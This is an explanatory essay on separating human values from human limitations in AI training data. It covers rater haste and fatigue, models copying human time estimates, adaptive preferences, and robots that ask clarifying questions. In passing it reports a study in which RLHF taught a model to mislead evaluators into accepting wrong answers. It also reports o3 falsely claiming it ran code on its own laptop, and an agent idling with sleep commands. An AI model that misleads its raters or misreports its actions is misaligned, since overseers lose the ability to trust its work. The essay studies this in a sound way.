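Haste is more likely than carelessness to affect all raters in the same way, because the people who design a rating task often set the same time limit for everyone. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of AI-written legal work, evaluators were instructed to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation, even if they felt that a precise answer needed longer. If an error takes half an hour to find, most evaluators will miss it, and adding more with the same limit will not help much.

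*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports experimental evidence that people with enough time were better at judging a source's relevance, trustworthiness and position.

Training on ratings can make this worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After the model had trained on a reward based on human preferences, the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about a text and by 18.3% for programming problems, although the model had not become better at either task. The study had no comparison group with unlimited time, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to haste.

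### Mistaking the order of cases for fatigue

Fatigue is harder to measure than haste, as a study of judges illustrates. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported that Israeli parole boards ruled in prisoners' favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session, almost never at the end, and about 65% of the time again after a food break. In *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice*, Corbyn reports the researchers' explanation that tired and hungry judges fall back on the easy option of denying parole. This would be a systematic error, so averaging many judges' decisions from the end of their sessions would preserve it.

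But the boards did not hear cases in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. Prisoners without a lawyer succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with one. That difference could explain some of the decline, but not all of a fall from 65% to almost zero.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used a simulation to show that case length could also matter, because favourable rulings took longer. Suppose granting parole takes ten minutes and refusing it takes five, and a judge can guess which kind of case is next. With seven minutes left before lunch, she will start a case only if it looks like a refusal. Every case she hears in those last minutes then ends in refusal, even if she is not tired. Glöckner concludes that the original study overestimated the effect,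 though a smaller effect is still possible. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* also notes that the figures for the very end of a session rest on few cases, because sessions varied in length.

The same difficulty arises with people who label data. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give. They also more often gave the same label several times in a row, which may mean they were paying less attention.

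This looks like fatigue, but the students' timetable also changed. By the later batches they had tests and assignments, and they often labelled the same tweet days apart. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this time gap the best predictor of agreement. But students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may have been working side by side and talking about it, so the gap itself may not be the cause.

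There is even less direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that stressful working conditions may shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, in which case averaging would not remove the shift. The paper proposes a test but reports no measurements, and it acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content.

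### What rest, random order and weighting can correct

Breaks can help only with tiredness that builds up during a session, but some variation has another source. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled phrases from research papers, including whether they found them annoying. One marked 5.6% of recent phrases as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate stayed level within each batch, so growing tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

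Putting the items in a different random order for each rater takes little effort and is more widely useful. If everyone sees the same answers last, tiredness causes a systematic error in the ratings of those answers. With random orders, each answer gets some fresh raters and some tired ones. Tiredness can still shift the overall level of the ratings, but it no longer affects particular answers more than others. Researchers can also measure fatigue by comparing early and late ratings of the same answer, which would avoid the problem that affected the parole study.

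Response times could help in another way, since people usually decide faster when their preference is stronger. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model of decisions, in which a preference builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold for one answer or the other. With the thresholds it assumes, the difference in value between answers A and B is

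v = (p_A − p_B) / 2T

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of choosing each answer and T is the average decision time, in the model's own units. If v is 4, people choose A 98.2% of the time and take 0.12 units on average. If v is 8, they choose it 99.97% of the time and take 0.06 units. The choices are almost the same, so they reveal little about how strong the preference is, but the decision time halves.

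Real response times are less informative, because a quick answer can come from an expert as well as from someone who has stopped reading carefully. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), raters' median time on a pair of stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, and one of the faster raters was a professional reader who kept a steady pace throughout.

In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing each rater's response times only with that rater's other times. In simulations, their reward model needed 61 to 83% as much data as a standard one to do equally well. When 227 people rated AI answers, using response times did not help, possibly because the raters also had to explain their choices, which took extra time.

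Kaufmann and colleagues got better results by using agreement among raters. Each pair of answers had four ratings, and when they treated agreement as a sign of a strong preference, the reward model's score on a separate test rose by 3.0 percentage points. This makes sense if disagreement comes mainly from slips. But tired raters who all take the same shortcut also agree, and this method would treat their shared error as a strong preference.

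## Human limitations that language models take over from text

Language models first train by predicting the next word in human-written text. This is behaviour cloning with writers as the demonstrators, and there are so many writers that most of their individual mistakes average out. But nearly everyone who has written about building a website worked at human speed and needed sleep. If they report that the job takes two weeks, that figure comes from limits they all share, so averaging does not remove it.

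A robot arm that clones slow human demonstrations becomes slow itself. A language model that learns from human text that a task takes two weeks still works at its own speed. It has learned only a description of human limits, which was true of the writers but is false when the model applies it to itself.

### Answering as if human

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests why a language model would take over human limitations from text. To predict text well, the model has to simulate the many kinds of people who write it or appear in it. Later training makes it answer as one character, an AI assistant, but it still builds that character partly from the people in its training text.

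When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an answer that referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which may just be a common turn of phrase. OpenAI's o3 is a stronger example. Its answers sometimes included claims that it had run code on its own MacBook and had made a mistake while copying a number by hand. It had no laptop or hands, so these answers attributed the error to a human limitation that o3 did not have.

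Emotional language may have the same source. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to be worse when it did. Marks and colleagues doubt that later training rewarded expressions of panic, since they do not help with the game. However, a difficult position in the game could cause both the panicky language and the worse reasoning.

Some characters in the training text are machines, so a model can also pick up limits that the text attributes to AI. Fortune (2024) describes ChatGPT telling a user that it could not browse the internet, then apparently doing so after the user said it could. People can browse the internet, so this supposed limit probably came from earlier versions of ChatGPT, which could not.

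### Minutes for work that takes seconds

Time estimates are easier to study, because researchers can compare them with the actual times. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave four models 68 short tasks, such as fixing a program or summarising a text. Each model forecast how long each task would take and then did it. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. They often forecast tens of seconds or minutes for work that took less than ten seconds.

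Two smaller models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, usually forecast times that were too short, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. They may still have been copying human estimates, because a human-scale guess that is too long for a fast machine can be too short for a slow one. But their forecasts had no reliable relation to how long the models took, so it is hard to tell what the forecasts were based on.

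Monperrus's *Coding agents sense of time* calls the tendency to overestimate how long tasks will take an "anthropocentric time bias". It attributes the bias to training text that describes human work and to the model's lack of a clock that would show it how fast it is. The lack of a clock helps to explain some other errors, such as GPT-4o's claim that it had spent 30 seconds on tasks that had run for ten minutes, but it does not explain why forecasts should be too long rather than too short.

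Garikaparthi also tested 11 pairs of tasks in which the task labelled harder was supposed to take a model less time. In one pair, a standard programming exercise took 4.7 seconds, while simply swapping two variables took 20.3. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two pairs, as one would expect if it judged time by difficulty. This is weak evidence because the other three models scored close to chance, four of the pairs differed by less than a second, and nobody had timed people on the tasks.

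In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three recent coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to do a job. Each agent predicted how long it would take on each of 222 tasks, then did the tasks in separate runs with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median time taken | Forecasts that were too long | Average ratio of forecast to time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
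| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | about 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 |

All three had the same median forecast, so Fable 5.1 may look better informed than Sol mainly because it works for longer. Garikaparthi found something similar when GPT-5 reasoned for longer. Its median forecast fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times the actual time, which he attributes to the longer work rather than to self-knowledge. The agents' forecasts did vary between tasks, however, rising roughly in proportion to the time the agents took.

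People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but these agents mostly overestimated. They could still have learned their forecasts from people. If a job takes a person three hours and people usually forecast two, a model that repeats the two-hour forecast but finishes in ten minutes will have greatly overestimated its own time.

### Whose time the models forecast

In an earlier experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long tasks would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional", using a fresh session for each of 4,100 questions. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for the human as for itself, and Sol about three times as long, whereas a model that simply repeated human durations would give the same answer in all three cases. Incidental wording is unlikely to explain the difference, because replacing "complete"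 with "finish" changed the forecasts by only about 10%.

The models distinguish their own speed from a person's. Fable 5 forecast that rebuilding a program called LuaJIT would take it 8 hours and a person 4,000 hours. When asked about a human, the models occasionally named the person who first did the work, so they were probably drawing on written accounts of it. When asked about themselves, they listed technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. They expected a human expert to do better at tasks that involved operating a desktop computer, so they did not assume that machines are always faster.

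On short tasks, neither model's estimates gave it any advantage over a person, but on long tasks the estimated advantage grew to about tenfold. The overestimates were also largest on short tasks. Both patterns would be expected if the models started from a human figure and reduced it only when the task was obviously long. People similarly stay too close to an anchor when they stop adjusting early.

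But the overestimates on short tasks could also come from the units, because the agents gave their forecasts in minutes. An agent that answers in whole minutes and never gives zero will be at least three times too high for a task that takes it 20 seconds, whatever it knows about its own speed. Garikaparthi asked for seconds and still found large overestimates, but with older models. Repeating the AgentTime forecasts in seconds would show how much of the overestimate comes from the units.

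The experiment compared forecasts only with one another, so it does not show whether the human figures were accurate. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, offers some evidence that models can estimate how long tasks take people. METR had a model estimate the length of coding tasks and judged the estimates reasonable, to within a factor of two to three.

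When people ask a coding agent how long a task will take, it may overestimate partly because the question doesn't specify whether a human or the agent will do the work. In the forum thread *Implementation timeline accuracy*, a user describes reminding a coding agent that it was an AI. The agent replied that it had been estimating for a human developer and gave a new figure, which was still about twice the time it needed.

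### Stopping early and sleeping

Monperrus argues that these estimates also affect what agents do. He describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, planning a feature in phases that add up to three or four weeks, then finishing in eleven minutes. He suggests that an agent that estimates a job will take weeks may make a small repair instead, or stop to ask whether to continue. He regards the breaks between phases as checkpoints for human fatigue. These are anecdotes, and an agent might divide up a job for other reasons, such as letting the user check each part.

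AgentTime also tested what agents do when a user tells them how long to work. Fable 5.1 stopped early 89% of the time on the longest request for each task and overran 79% of the time on the shortest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's explanation is that it mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the request. That is simpler than supposing it copied the similar human error of overestimating short durations and underestimating long ones, and copied tiredness would not explain the overruns.

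GPT-6 Astra kept much closer to the requested time, partly by waiting. In 14 of 158 runs, it seemed to finish the task and then ran a sleep command. The instruction to keep working for a set time is enough to explain these pauses, whereas the woman in the kitchen sat down because she was tired.

### Shorter answers in December

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. Some suggested it had learned from its training text that people slow down in December. A developer, Rob Lynch, tested the idea by sending GPT-4 Turbo the same programming request 954 times, half with a date in May and half with a date in December. According to his post, which Willison (2023) reproduces, the answers had an average length of 4,298 with the May date and 4,086 with the December date. By Lynch's statistical test, this 5% difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

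Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, could not reproduce the result with 240 answers (Science Times, 2023). He also objected to Lynch's use of a t-test, which assumes normally distributed data, because the lengths were not normally distributed. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* covers the same objection.

The objection is fairly weak, because a t-test usually works well with hundreds of answers in each group, even when the data are not normal. Arawjo's failure to repeat the result matters more. Lynch's figures imply that the two months differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Arawjo would have detected a difference that large about 95% of the time if he had 240 answers for each month, and about three-quarters of the time if he had 240 in total. So the true effect is probably smaller than Lynch's result suggested, and there may be no effect.

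Even a real difference would not show that the model had copied people's holidays. Lynch tested only one request and two months, and small changes in wording can affect a model's output for no obvious reason. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the AgentTime forecasts by more than 5%, although those were time estimates, not answer lengths. The computer scientist Matei Zaharia told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed, but he also said the effect was small enough to be due to chance.

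Lynch's test also did not explain the original complaints. OpenAI said that it had not updated the model since 11 November and had not intended any change. By February 2024, according to Fortune, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT should now be much less lazy. But the holidays were over by then, which could also have explained any improvement.

### Misconceptions and errors of reasoning

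Models can also repeat people's false beliefs. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a model that has learned the popular belief may answer that you will get arthritis. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 answered them wrongly, so the score probably exaggerates how often it repeated misconceptions in ordinary use.

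Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions, although they did better on similar questions about ordinary facts. This is a better sign of copying, because a larger model predicts human text more accurately, including its popular errors.

At first, language models also made some of the reasoning errors that people make. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people immediately say that the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that language models gave more of these intuitive wrong answers as they grew larger, but that the models behind ChatGPT mostly avoided them.

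Some recent behaviour by language models still resembles human bias. *Your agents are not time aware*, an earlier account of the AgentTime research, describes agents that could read one another's messages while working together. After one agent gave a time estimate, the next agent's estimate was typically within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in similar cases without such a message. This looks like anchoring, but relying on another agent's estimate may be sensible for an agent without a clock.

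### What later training removes

The ChatGPT result suggests that later training can remove an inherited error from a model's answers, but the model may still retain what it learned from human text. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that many of the internal features a model develops while learning to predict text still represent similar concepts after later training. On their account, later training mainly changes which character the model plays.

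Erasing everything a model has learned about human limits would be a mistake. Someone who asks how long it will take to paint a bedroom needs to know how long a person would take. The model has to keep that knowledge and estimate the time for its own work separately.

Sometimes developers just prevent the error from appearing. According to a third-party page on *Claude Code*, the agent is instructed never to predict how long a task will take, for itself or for users. This rule keeps users from seeing wrong estimates, but if Monperrus is right about how estimates affect an agent's decisions, the agent might still abandon a job because it expects the work to take weeks.

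Feedback may improve a model's estimates. When Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one forecast had been, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. The tasks differed before and after the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from the change in tasks.

Newer models do not always misjudge their own work in the same direction as older ones. In AgentTime's early studies, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points, which resembles human overconfidence. Of the newer models, Opus 5 usually underrated its work, while GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own. The older models rated themselves at the end of the task and the newer ones in reply to a separate question, so the change may not be due to training alone.

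### Separating copying from other causes

The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on documents that give different completion times for people doing the same jobs. If each copy's forecasts for its own work followed the times in its documents, that would be strong evidence that the model takes its forecasts from human times. Marks and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training had included no examples of this.

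Researchers could also tell a model how fast it generates text, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggest for future work. If its time forecasts then became accurate, the main problem was probably missing information. If they stayed close to human durations, copying would be a more likely explanation. Running the same model at different speeds without telling it would be less informative, because a model without a clock might give the same forecasts whether it was copying humans or only lacked information about its speed.

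Another approach is to time people and models on the same tasks, choosing tasks that are slow for one and quick for the other. If a model copies human forecasts of how long tasks take, it should give longer forecasts for tasks that take people longer, even when the tasks take the model equally long. The model might also give longer forecasts for those tasks because they are harder, so some tasks should be easy but slow for people, such as copying out a long list.

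To test the December claim, researchers could compare answers across every month, using many different requests in several languages. They would also need to measure whether people write less in December, which Lynch assumed. Copying would be a plausible cause if answers in each language became shorter in the months when people write shorter text in that language. If lengths varied just as much between two dates in the same week, the month would have little effect.

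## Testing and asking whether a person would keep the behaviour

Researchers can retrain a language model on different documents to find out where its forecasts come from. They can't do that to a person, but the household robot can watch the woman in other circumstances or ask her what she wants. It needs to do something like this because it can't tell her values from her limitations by her behaviour alone.

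The learner could use either of two tests to decide whether a behaviour expresses a value. A behaviour passes the persistence test if the person continues it once the constraint is gone. It passes the endorsement test if she would want to keep it after thinking it over with the relevant facts in mind.

| Behaviour | Continues without the sling | She endorses it on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying one plate at a time | No | No |
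| Washing the cup by hand, if the dishwasher would strip its rim | Yes | Yes |
| Washing the cup by hand, if it is dishwasher-safe | Yes | No |
| Sitting down halfway, if a guest sat with her | No | Yes |

The tests disagree in the last two rows. If the cup is dishwasher-safe and she doesn't know it, she will keep washing it by hand after her arm heals, but she would stop if she knew. Removing the sling shows only what the sling was causing. Her false belief is also a constraint, and correcting it too would make the tests agree, but the robot would first have to think of it.

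In the last row, she sat down because she was tired, and a guest joined her for a chat. With a healthy arm she no longer needs the rest, so she clears the table in one go. But when she thinks about it, she misses the conversation and would like to stop for five minutes, even though her original rest was an artifact.

The robot can settle the cup case by telling her the cup is dishwasher-safe. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, raises a harder case. Someone values smoking because he falsely believes it barely affects his health, and he would not smoke otherwise. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help him smoke and leaves the question open. Telling him the facts would work only if he believed them.

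### What a better-informed self would want

The endorsement test has a long history in philosophy. In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, an idealised version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are what is good for Lonnie.

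Lonnie-Plus advises Lonnie instead of choosing for himself because the two need different things. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. That person should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would have no wish to, because they would already know.

The woman and the robot also need different advice. The robot should ask what she would want a helper with two working arms to do, not whether she was right to carry the plates as she did.

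Critics doubt that anyone could be such an adviser. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, the philosopher David Sobel calls the approach unworkable. According to the LessWrong post, one of his objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many possible advisers, who may disagree. Another is that some lives can be judged only by living them, so the adviser would have to live each possible life, forget it before starting the next, and finally recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubts that anyone could still judge each life fairly after that, or even stay sane. Someone without a limitation may also be a poor judge of life with it. Sobel worries that an adviser used to perfection might conclude that her limited self would be better off dead, much as people might judge their own lives after severe brain damage.

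Connie Rosati makes two further objections, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. The first is that a fully informed adviser must have emotional capacities that the person may lack. Someone who lacks empathy and freely points out her friends' faults may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. The second is that nobody could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness while keeping a personality that could prefer one of them. Norlin replies that Rosati has not shown such an adviser to be impossible. He adds that her arguments count only against accounts that require complete information, and that she might accept one that required only what the person is capable of knowing.

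That weaker version is enough for the kitchen example, because the robot only has to determine whether the woman would still wash the cup by hand if she were rested and knew what the dishwasher does to painted china. It does not have to compare whole lives.

If a person's wishes are what make things good for her, why should anyone correct them? The philosopher David Enoch compares correcting wishes to repairing a watch. People repair watches because the time does not depend on the watch, so he thinks correcting wishes makes sense only if there is a right answer that does not depend on them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, disagrees, although he had criticised full-information accounts himself. He describes a test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours and make sure she is about equally hungry each time, so that she knows what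 each flavour is really like. They can do this without an opinion about which flavour should win. Similarly, a designer can improve the conditions under which a person answers a robot's questions without deciding what the answers ought to be.

### Preferences that limits have shaped

A constraint that lasts long enough can change what someone wants. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how the preference formed, through a process that eased the fox's frustration without his noticing. Martha Nussbaum also considers the outcome. She counts a preference as adaptive if limited options changed it and it now favours something worse.

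Suppose the woman's arm had never recovered, and after ten years she likes clearing the table slowly, one plate at a time. If an operation then restored her arm, she might keep the habit and sincerely endorse it. The habit would then pass both tests, even though it began with an injury. Carrying single plates was an artifact in the first months, but it is no longer one if she would keep doing it after the operation.

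Discounting such preferences is risky. Few preferences come from careful reasoning, so Elster's standard would exclude many that nobody finds suspicious. Nussbaum's standard requires someone to decide first that the person has settled for less. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Elizabeth Barnes objects to using the idea against disabled people who say they are content with their bodies. Anyone who dismisses this testimony as adaptation has already assumed that disability makes life worse, which is the point in dispute. Other critics have made a similar complaint about Western feminists who treat the preferences of women in poor countries as products of oppression.

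In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither of the usual accounts of adaptive preferences, one based on autonomy and the other on well-being, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives. We can also separate what someone should want from what others owe her. A city can build ramps for a wheelchair user who says she is happy without them, and doing so doesn't imply that she is wrong.

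When a limitation has produced a person's preference, a robot has reason to ask about the preference but not to ignore it. This matters most when the limitation is permanent, because what a disabled person would do with a different body may reveal little about what she values in her own.

Both tests rest on the assumption that a machine should aim to satisfy a person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that preferences change with time and context, and that someone may have no settled way of trading one value against another. A single reward function may therefore fail to represent even one person's values. They propose that machines should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone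 affected should help negotiate those standards. Preferences would still be evidence about what a good assistant should do.

This proposal would help the robot when the tests disagree or when it has not yet run either. A good household assistant would not risk putting an old painted cup in the dishwasher after only one evening's observation, even if doing so seemed slightly more likely to be acceptable. But no general standard for assistants can show whether this particular cup matters to her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their arguments as brief and as a research agenda, not as decisive.

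### Changing the circumstances

The most direct procedure is to lift the constraint and watch what happens. More observation under the same constraint is no substitute. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show why by treating each choice a perfectly rational person makes as an inequality:

w · (Φ(chosen) − Φ(rejected)) ≥ 0

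Here Φ lists the features of a course of action, such as how long it takes and whether the cup breaks, and w lists how much the person values each feature. Every inequality rules out some possible values of w. Even a hundred evenings with the sling would give the robot no inequality about stacks of plates, because the woman never has the chance to reject a stack. The robot could get several from one evening without the sling.

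Larian and colleagues' algorithm first picks the environments that would rule out the most possible rewards, then picks the feedback to collect in each. The rewards learned this way led to better decisions in new environments than rewards learned from the same amount of feedback chosen evenly. Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities most when there were only five pieces of each kind of feedback, because a single demonstration implies many inequalities. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two courses of action narrowed them most, because people can compare things that they would never demonstrate.

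When nobody can lift the constraint, the robot can make it irrelevant by offering to help. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the woman likes to carry the plates herself. If she does, she refuses help with probability 0.9. If she doesn't, she still refuses with probability 0.3, out of politeness or because she doesn't trust the robot. A refusal raises the probability that she likes carrying them from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 0.43. If she accepts, it falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.56), or 0.03. Accepting help is the clearer signal because people have many reasons to refuse.

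The robot can also compare her behaviour when she is rested and when she is tired. If she leaves the roasting tin in the sink only late at night, tiredness is the likely cause. But this comparison is hard to interpret. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger changes how impatient people are and how they judge risk, and that scarcity makes them care more about immediate relief. So tiredness may change what a person wants, as well as making her worse at getting it. Sitting down is worth more to her when she is exhausted, and a robot that considered only what she wanted when rested would undervalue it.

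One solution is to ask her, when she is rested, what the robot should do on evenings when she is tired. This resembles Railton's arrangement, with the rested woman advising the tired one, except that she may not vividly remember how tiredness feels. No published work seems to have tested either this method or the offer of help as a way to tell artifacts from values.

### Asking about what was hard to show

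Researchers have tested targeted questions more directly. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the laptop doesn't matter to them, or perhaps they couldn't attend to everything at once. Their model gives each feature of the movement its own rationality parameter:

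P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here τ is a movement, φᵢ measures its feature i, θᵢ is how much the person values that feature, and βᵢ is how consistently they attended to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects behaviour. If the distance to the laptop varies at random, the product is near zero, and the robot can't determine whether the person didn't value the distance or didn't attend to it consistently.

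The robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It compares the variation in each feature with the variation produced by simulated demonstrators when they attend to that feature and when they ignore it. A language model removes features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then explains what it is unsure about, for example how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations that take this into account. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes high βᵢ for the features it named and low βᵢ for the rest. It assumes the reverse for the original demonstrations.

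Guo and colleagues used similar reasoning to speed up robots, but their method let a robot go faster wherever there was variation. The approach here is more cautious because it uses variation only as a reason to ask whether a person would keep the behaviour.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot perform the task, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. The researchers then used each learned reward function to choose movements and scored them by the true reward, scaled so that the best and worst available movements differed by 1.

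| What people received before demonstrating | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's own attempt | −0.016 |
| An explanation | +0.021 |

Extra demonstrations without an explanation made the result slightly worse. The gain from explained demonstrations was small and depended on a special weighting of the demonstrations. Without that weighting, explained demonstrations also lowered the score, by 0.017. When the weighting was applied in all three conditions, the differences between them were not statistically significant. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by justifying the robot's assumption about what people were attending to. People who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it was getting wrong.

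The study doesn't show that a robot can find out whether someone values a feature. The researchers told everyone beforehand to keep the cup upright, stay low and avoid the laptop and people, and the robot's explanation always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all, which would be closer to the endorsement test.

The method can also miss artifacts. The woman in the sling carries exactly one plate on every trip, so the robot would conclude that she attends carefully to the size of her loads and would never ask about it. Looking for variation can reveal a value that a limitation has hidden, but not a limitation that makes behaviour uniform. The language model's filter could also cause problems, because the researchers asked it what a typical person would consider necessary, and a typical person would not care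 about one old cup.

### Choosing a question

Asking for another demonstration returns the work to someone who has already found it difficult. In October 2026 the same researchers proposed letting the robot do more of it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows two movements and the person picks the better one. Before it starts, the robot keeps what it has learned about the features people demonstrated well, discards what it thinks it knows about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones are worth almost nothing. It then asks the question with the largest expected information gain:

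gain = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

H(w) is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about what the person values, and the second term is the entropy the robot expects to remain after the answer.

Suppose the kitchen robot thinks it equally likely that the woman washed the cup by hand to protect it and that she did so only because she couldn't load the dishwasher with one arm. The entropy is log 2, or 0.69. The robot asks whether it may put the cup in the dishwasher. She says yes with probability 0.05 if she wants to protect the cup, and with probability 0.9 if she doesn't. A yes would leave an entropy of 0.21 and a no would leave 0.31. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the average is 0.26, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.43 on average. Asking whether she wants clean dishes wouldn't reduce it at all, because she would say yes in either case. A good question has an answer that the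 robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

Information gain does not measure how much depends on the answer. Suppose that washing the cup by hand wastes 1 unit of the robot's time whenever it is unnecessary, and that ruining the rim would be a loss of 50 units. Until the robot knows more, it should wash the cup by hand, which wastes 0.5 units an evening on average. If answering takes 2 units of the woman's attention and she answers reliably, the time saved makes up for the question after four evenings on average. Asking would not be worthwhile for a guest's cup that leaves the house tomorrow.

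In simulations covering 20 combinations of task and neglected features, the new method scored 13.0% higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The paper's headline figure of 30.8% comes from the best single case, after four questions.

Twelve people then answered ten questions on each of two tasks, under four conditions. The researchers varied whether the robot used its improved starting beliefs and whether it explained which feature to focus on. Each change improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced people's overall workload, though people did not significantly prefer them. As in the earlier study, the researchers specified what participants should care about and gave the robot a correct list of neglected features.

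Choosing between movements was much less physically demanding than guiding the arm, with an average rating of 3.8 compared with 31.7 in the earlier study. However, overall workload was not significantly lower (17.4 against 24.2), and the two studies had different participants.

In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations that focused attention on it helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. The robot learned about the neglected feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others. One participant was also unsure how much to prioritise the named feature. If the robot asks the woman only whether she would like the cup washed by hand, she may say yes. The robot would learn more by asking whether she would still want that if the washing kept the kitchen noisy for another ten minutes.

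### Answers from the same tired person

The limits that shaped a person's behaviour also affect their answers to questions about it. If the robot asks at the end of a long day, the woman may say that the dishwasher is fine because she wants to sit down. If she wrongly believes that the dishwasher would harm the cup, she will say so with complete confidence.

Wording can also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die, although the probabilities were the same. People's stated preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. So asking may partly create the preference it is meant to reveal. The robot can reduce this risk by asking about important matters twice, on different days and in different words.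 If the answers conflict, the person may have no settled view, and the robot should choose whatever is easiest to undo.

Asking for a reason is often more useful than asking for a preference. In an example from de Font-Reaulx, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. A learner that records only that she values being vaccinated cannot infer that she would welcome other ways of staying well. If the woman who washes the cup by hand explains that the dishwasher would strip its rim, the robot can check whether she is right and take the same care with a painted bowl it has never seen her wash. People sometimes give reasons that are not their real ones, so the robot should treat her explanation as evidence and compare it with what she does.

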